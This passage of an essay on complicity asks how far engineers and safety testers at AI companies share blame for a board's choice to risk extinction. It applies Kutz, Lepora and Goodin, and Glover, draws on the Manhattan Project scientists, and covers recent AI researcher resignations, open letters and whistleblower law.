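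A court order to stop development could prevent all three versions of the board's decision, because it wouldn't depend on the directors' intentions or on anyone's death. But it would bind only the companies in the case, and they could appeal. A judge in San Francisco also can't stop a developer in another country from building the same system.

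## The responsibility of individual researchers

Courts deal mainly with companies and their directors, but hundreds of engineers and researchers did most of the work on the system in the earlier example of the five board members. Nearly all of them could each say that the system would have turned out much the same without their own contribution. Philosophers who write about complicity (responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out) disagree about how good a defense that is.

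### Taking part in a joint project

In February 1945, more than a thousand British and American aircraft bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. If one airman had not flown, roughly the same number would have died. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability* of his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz nevertheless argues that each airman is accountable for the raid, because they carried it out together and each intentionally took part.

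In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes Kutz's principle that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz therefore rejects the common assumption that people are accountable only for harms they made a difference to, or for events they control. He compares joint action to a picnic for which one friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese. Each friend can say "we had a picnic", and each member of a group that does wrong likewise has to say "we did it".

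This gives each airman a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa didn't have, as *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, but it doesn't make him guilty of 25,000 murders. He ought to feel regret and examine his conduct, and perhaps he should work for peace afterwards.

Kutz also gives an example that is closer to an AI engineer's work than a bombing raid is. An engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Even if he dislikes the land mines, Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the board in version B expects a 10% chance of extinction, and who helps finish the system, is taking part in the release.

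The principle may cover too many people. A cook in the company's cafeteria also knowingly helps keep the company running, but it would be odd to hold the cook as responsible as the engineer.

### How much each person contributes

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. In their 2017 précis of the book, they require that an accomplice's act contribute, or at least potentially contribute, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together, such as the five directors, are principals rather than accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for an accomplice's blame:

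blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted freely, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. Contribution depends on how essential the person's help was, how directly it led to the harm and whether they could have undone it, among other things. Shared purpose is how far they wanted what the wrongdoers wanted. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but is not responsible and so not to blame.

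Suppose three people work for the board. Ana makes training more efficient, Ben tests the system for dangerous behavior, and Carla looks after the office network and hopes that AI will succeed humanity. All three know what the board is planning. The table scores them from 0 to 1. Badness is set at 1 for version A, in which the board wants humanity to die out, and 0.5 for version B. "Shared purpose" means sharing the board's wish for replacement, since wanting to cure diseases shouldn't count against anyone. It is zero for everyone in version B because that board has no such wish.

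| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose in version A | Blame in version B | Blame in version A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, training efficiency | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Ben, safety testing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Carla, office network | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Ana contributes most because her work makes the system more powerful and gets it built sooner. Ben understands the danger best, which raises his responsibility. He also contributes something, because the board relies on his tests when it approves the release. If his tests made the system much safer, his contribution could be zero or negative.

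The scores are guesses, but the change in Carla's rank is informative. She does the same minor job in both versions, yet she is the most to blame in version A and the least to blame in version B. Nearly all of her blame in version A comes from what she wants, which seems excessive when Ana has done far more to make extinction possible. The formula also doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so Carla would get almost as much blame for sharing her colleagues' aims if they were only stealing office supplies.

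If the board in version A kept its plan secret, Ana and Ben would not be responsible for the extermination, though they might still be responsible for building something they knew was dangerous.

### What the atomic scientists did

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his memoir, he recalls General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Late that year, when it became evident that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless, but insisted that he tell nobody his real reason for leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland,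 and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His departure did nothing to stop the bomb, and because he had to keep quiet, he couldn't persuade anyone else to leave. He achieved much more afterwards, when he moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

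Others raised objections from within the project. In June 1945 seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Their report, known as the Franck Report, proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, who had signed the report, then collected about 70 signatures on a petition dated July 17, the day after the Trinity test. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. Groves held on to the petition until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

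Most scientists stayed, and Rotblat writes that the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those with scruples most often told him that they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right and would join the debate after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and others feared for their careers.

After the war, many of the scientists who had stayed on the Manhattan Project campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Politicians listened partly because these scientists had built the bomb. By then, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Waiting until afterwards would be a much worse plan for employees of a company whose AI system might leave nobody to hold the debate.

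Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more limited refusal. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that was useful for guided missiles, Wiener turned him down. He published his reasons in *The Atlantic* in January 1947, adding that he didn't intend to publish future work that might do harm in the hands of militarists. His refusal probably didn't delay any missile. But unlike Rotblat in 1944, he could explain his decision in public, so other scientists could consider whether to do the same.

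### Resignations and the employees' letter

AI researchers who resign can also reach the public. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race to get there first.

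Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Two Anthropic employees who stayed also supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added in the same post that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

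The next month David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to operate like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

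Many more employees have signed letters than have resigned. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. A copy of the signatory list from that day has 1,134 entries, and more than 1,300 people had signed by August.

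The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so signing hardly meant opposing management. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may just value their privacy, but their anonymity suggests that employees can feel exposed even when they agree with their bosses.

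The letter and the resignations show legislators that the danger worries people who work on the technology, and they probably made it easier for the executives to call for a slowdown that autumn. No resignation is known to have stopped a release.

### "Someone else would do it"

A researcher thinking of resigning may conclude that the company would just hire someone else. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines the same argument from a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. Glover thinks people who judge acts by their results will find it hard to refute. He accepts that taking the job isn't wrong if it really would make no difference, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than people suppose.

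One mistake is to treat a very small contribution as nothing. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody. Yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch.

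The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. If the departure of 500 of them would delay a dangerous release by a year, each one who leaves accounts for about 18 hours of delay. But sometimes the effect depends on a sharp threshold. In an election, one more vote for a candidate who is losing badly doesn't change the result. Likewise, a company might be able to replace the first hundred researchers who leave and still release the system on schedule, though nobody who resigned could be sure where the threshold was.

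Glover also lists side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses the job could do something more useful, while the person who takes it instead might not have done so otherwise. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues and encourage further refusals, until the work loses its respectability. The scientist can also campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway works only if the company could immediately find an equally capable replacement, the researcher has no better option, and the resignation would influence nobody. The last two conditions are unlikely to hold for a well-known AI researcher with savings and other offers, but they are more plausible for a junior engineer with a family to support.

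Some people would refuse to help with a wrong even if refusing made no difference. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires such people but worries that they may put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) raises a related objection to Glover, that people may have a duty to do their fair share even when the result doesn't depend on it. An employee could reasonably think they have a similar duty to refuse to help with a wrong.

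### "I do more good inside"

Employees who stay often hope to make the company safer. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if nothing else would achieve some greater good, as when an aid agency has to supply a warlord to feed starving people. But they think the agency should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, even if its intentions are good.

The defense holds for an AI researcher only if they have some real influence over what the company does and are willing to use it. The good they do this way must also outweigh the danger added by the rest of their work. Hubinger and Marks can point to public warnings that carry extra weight because they come from current staff. But the Franck Report shows how little influence even distinguished insiders may have once their superiors have decided.

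The defense is also easy to keep using after it stops being true. Rotblat's colleagues found new reasons to continue when the danger of a German bomb disappeared. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave and giving a copy to a friend. One such condition might be the company releasing a model over the safety team's objections.

This resembles the companies' argument that they must race because a less careful rival would otherwise win, and the two arguments can support each other. A researcher stays to keep the company responsible, and the company cites its responsible researchers as a reason it should be first.

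### "I only do safety work"

Ben could say that his job is to prevent a disaster, so he can't be complicit in one. Kutz discusses a similar claim by Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university lab on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that her insistence on the narrower description suggests she knows this.

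Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because people can be very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask instead whether Miriam's account of her role is consistent with the organization's aims and rules. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorized killings while the authorized murders continued. The rules he enforced were those of a murderous organization. AI companies are nothing like the SS, but a safety tester should still ask what the tests are for. If the company uses them only to decide how to release a system, and never whether to release it, the tester is helping with the release.

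Whether Ben reduces the danger depends on what the board would do without him. Suppose his work cuts the risk of the release from 10% to 9%. If the board would have gone ahead anyway, he has made everyone safer. But if the board would have waited a year without his reassuring report, and research in that year would have cut the risk to 5%, then his report has nearly doubled the risk, from 5% to 9%. Safety research can also make a model more obedient and so easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model.

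The excuse holds only if the work reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding up or legitimizing the release. Ben would have a stronger excuse if he could publish his findings, or if a bad result could stop the release. Research that every developer can use, such as a better way to detect deception, is easier to defend than a safety report written for one launch.

### When a leader wants replacement

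Suppose Ben hears the chief executive say it would be fine for AI to replace humanity. He should first try to find out whether this is an opinion or a plan. Even if it is only an opinion, an executive who holds it may be too relaxed about a worrying test result, so Ben has good reason to tell the board and ask it to keep the executive out of release decisions.

If the executive is planning replacement, Ben should stop contributing immediately. Continuing would make him complicit under any of these theories, and he could be criminally liable too. Resigning quietly wouldn't be enough, because the plan could continue without him. He should tell the authorities what he knows and warn colleagues who are unknowingly helping. He shouldn't rely on an internal hotline, because it may lead back to the executive.

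Ben has more options if his leader dreads replacement but is willing to risk it. Honest colleagues may disagree about the size of the risk, and he can argue for delay, demand an outside review, and stay on if one of the defenses above really applies. But if the company is hiding the risk from the people who bear it, he should report that, even if everyone involved means well.

Sabotage is much harder to justify than reporting. Among thousands of employees, the one most likely to destroy a system is the one most alarmed by it, and that person may well be wrong. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. A report lets other people check the evidence before anyone acts. Sabotage might be defensible if a plan to kill everyone were about to succeed and nobody else could stop it in time.

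### Whistleblower protection

Employees who speak out can lose a lot. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

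Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect Ben but probably not Ana or Carla. Ana and Carla could still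 use ordinary whistleblower laws to report a plan for mass murder, because that is a crime, but not to report a 10% gamble that is legal. The act protects reports to managers and government authorities, not to the press, so it wouldn't cover a magazine essay or a post on X.

Version C, the permanent handover, may fall outside the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage, and the board in version C expects none of these. So the act might not protect an employee who warned the state that the company was about to peacefully end human self-government. Congress was still considering federal proposals in August 2026, and Sayidali and colleagues want it to broaden them before passing them.
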